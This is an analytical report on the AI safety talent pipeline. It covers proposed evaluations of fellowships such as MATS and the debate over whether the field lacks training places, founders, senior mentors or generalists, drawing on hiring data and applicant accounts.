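An evaluation specialist who audited 17 training programs in 2026 found that none had published a comparison with rejected applicants, and only two had published a response rate for the survey they based their claims on. The specialist proposed using regression discontinuity, which compares people just above an admission cutoff with people just below it. The two groups should be nearly equal in ability, so a large difference in their careers 18 months later would be good evidence of the program's effect.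 Organizers already have the scores, and most people's employers are public information.

In summer 2026, MATS mentors ranked 189 applicants, and 126 received offers. The other 63 would be a suitable comparison group. With groups this small, a difference of less than about 15 percentage points could easily be due to chance, so several programs would need to pool their data. Many of the 63 may have joined another fellowship, in which case the study would measure the benefit of MATS over the next-best program rather than over no program. The study would also show little about the strongest fellows, who were never close to the cutoff.

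Kidd replied to the audit that MATS mainly aims to get strong people into AI safety quickly, and that bringing in people who would never have entered is not its only purpose. He opposed admitting applicants at random for a study, saying that weaker fellows would waste the best mentors' time. The specialist answered that a comparison using past applicants would not change anyone's admission. Kidd's objection therefore gives MATS no reason to avoid this cheaper study.

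### What limits the field's growth

More fellowship places would increase the number of people working in AI safety if employers lack trained newcomers, but would mostly add to the number of people looking for jobs if employers lack something else. People who run programs, hire staff and apply for jobs disagree about what employers lack.

#### Kidd's case for more programs and founders

According to Kidd's *AI safety undervalues founders*, the number of working researchers grows 25% a year, while applications to MATS grow 50% a year from mentors and faster still from fellows. Kidd wants the field to become 10 to 100 times larger in eight years, which would take annual growth of 33% to 78%. At 25%, it would become only six times larger. He concludes that the main constraints are training programs and founders, meaning people who start new organizations. He acknowledges a conflict of interest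 because he runs a training program.

Programs that produce founders can increase the number of jobs as well as the number of people who want them, and the data on jobs support this argument. Organizations that started after 2022 had 433 of the roughly 1,100 full-time equivalents in McAleese's 2025 count. MATS alumni helped found Apollo Research, Timaeus and Simplex, which together had 29 of them. One respondent to the 2024 survey said that Apollo would not exist without MATS.

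The case for more training places is weaker. Applications have risen, but that does not show that employers want more graduates. Kidd did not publish the calculation behind his 1.25. It is close to McAleese's fitted growth of 21% a year for technical staff, but Kidd had supplied McAleese with data. The LessWrong critic who disputed the quality of MATS fellows also argued that large employers such as Anthropic and Google DeepMind can already hire many people, so the field can grow without new organizations. The critic thought that some of this growth would do harm, and wanted founders who understood the whole problem well. Kidd replied that a great founder would add more to the field by starting something new than by joining an existing employer.

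#### Mentors and senior staff

MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 and concluded instead that many talented junior researchers were entering the field, but organizations did not have enough senior people to supervise them. A senior researcher can mentor only a few juniors well, even when there is money to hire more. Employers therefore chose people who needed little supervision and relied heavily on recommendations from colleagues they trusted. Some larger organizations could have supervised more people but could not get approval to hire them.

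Interviewees also expected AI to reduce the demand for junior technical work within two to five years. Junior engineers often accept badly designed AI-written code that experienced engineers would notice. If the interviewees are right, some fellows are training for jobs that employers will soon stop offering.

MATS did not present the interviews as a quantitative study, and it spoke to fewer people in governance. But the finding is more credible because it isn't favorable to MATS, which trains mostly newcomers. The interviews do support fellowships as a way for employers to observe candidates for months before hiring them. Some interviewees wanted three-month projects to be longer. Others suggested four-week work trials, which could assess four to five times as many candidates but would produce less research.

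METR, which tests the abilities of advanced AI models, has the same difficulty. Its founder, Beth Barnes, told Business Insider that METR could raise the money to become many times larger but could not find enough people, according to a Chinese summary, 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026). METR had 35 staff in August 2026, about 13% more than the 31 McAleese listed a year earlier. That growth rate is half of Kidd's rate for the field. METR was offering salaries of up to $503,000, so a general shortage of applicants is unlikely.

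Job advertisements also lean toward senior people. AIS Hiring Snapshot's *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (2026) collected 69 open roles from the hiring systems of eight AI safety organizations on June 17, 2026. Only 6%, about four roles, were early-career, meaning the title included a word such as "intern" or "fellow" or the description asked for no more than two years' experience. Another 46% had explicitly senior titles, and most of the rest did not clearly indicate seniority. Eleven roles stated a minimum number of years' experience, with a median of four.

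Because senior posts probably take longer to fill, a count on a single day exaggerates their share of all hires. A vacancy open for eight months is four times as likely to be counted as one open for two. The count also misses organizations without a public feed. Even if the true share of early-career openings were several times higher, most fellows would still be competing for a minority of the jobs.

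#### Generalists

Kairos and Constellation think the most serious shortage is of generalists, such as program managers, recruiters, grantmakers and chiefs of staff. They based this on running training programs and on conversations with about 30 senior leaders. Organizations told them that a research vacancy often attracts dozens of qualified people. An operations or management vacancy may receive hundreds of applications, of which zero to five meet the basic requirements of competence, commitment to the mission and knowledge of the field. Kairos and Constellation estimated that existing programs lead to only five to ten hires a year in fieldbuilding, the work of bringing people into the field and supporting them.

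Kairos and Constellation were promoting their own program for generalists, and the hiring figures are anecdotal. But their argument is compatible with MATS's interviews. An organization that cannot find a manager or a head of operations cannot take on many junior researchers. Kidd's call for more founders also concerns a shortage of people who can build organizations, so his position is closer to theirs than his call for more training places suggests.

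#### Applicants' experience

Applicants have described a crowded market for several years. In *Experiences and learnings from both sides of the AI safety job market* (2023), an applicant who had also worked on hiring guessed that most technology companies doing safety work received more than 100 applications per position. Even a candidate in the top five was more likely to be rejected than hired. *Stop Applying And Get To Work* (2025) describes seven months of applying for jobs and fellowships and concludes that "entry-level" posts had become practically impossible for entry-level people to get. In *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* (December 2, 2026), Garg reported several months of mostly unsuccessful applications in the field.

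These accounts come from people who chose to write about a difficult search, and successful applicants have less reason to write about theirs. But employers report similar numbers. One organization told interviewers in 2026 that it had received 670 applications for a single special-projects role.

Like the fellowships' application totals, these counts include the same people many times. If 1,440 fellows each sent 50 applications across 385 openings, the average opening would receive about 190 applications, even though there would be fewer than four fellows per opening. High application counts are therefore consistent with the corrected ratios.

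They are also consistent with a shortage of suitable candidates, since employers can reject nearly everyone and leave a post vacant for months. But one hiring manager in the same interviews regularly found at least 20 people per round who looked qualified to advance, so a strict or slow selection process may explain some vacancies. Employers could distinguish these cases by publishing, for each type of role, how long posts stayed open, how many applicants met the requirements and why any searches failed. None of the organizations in this dispute has published such data.
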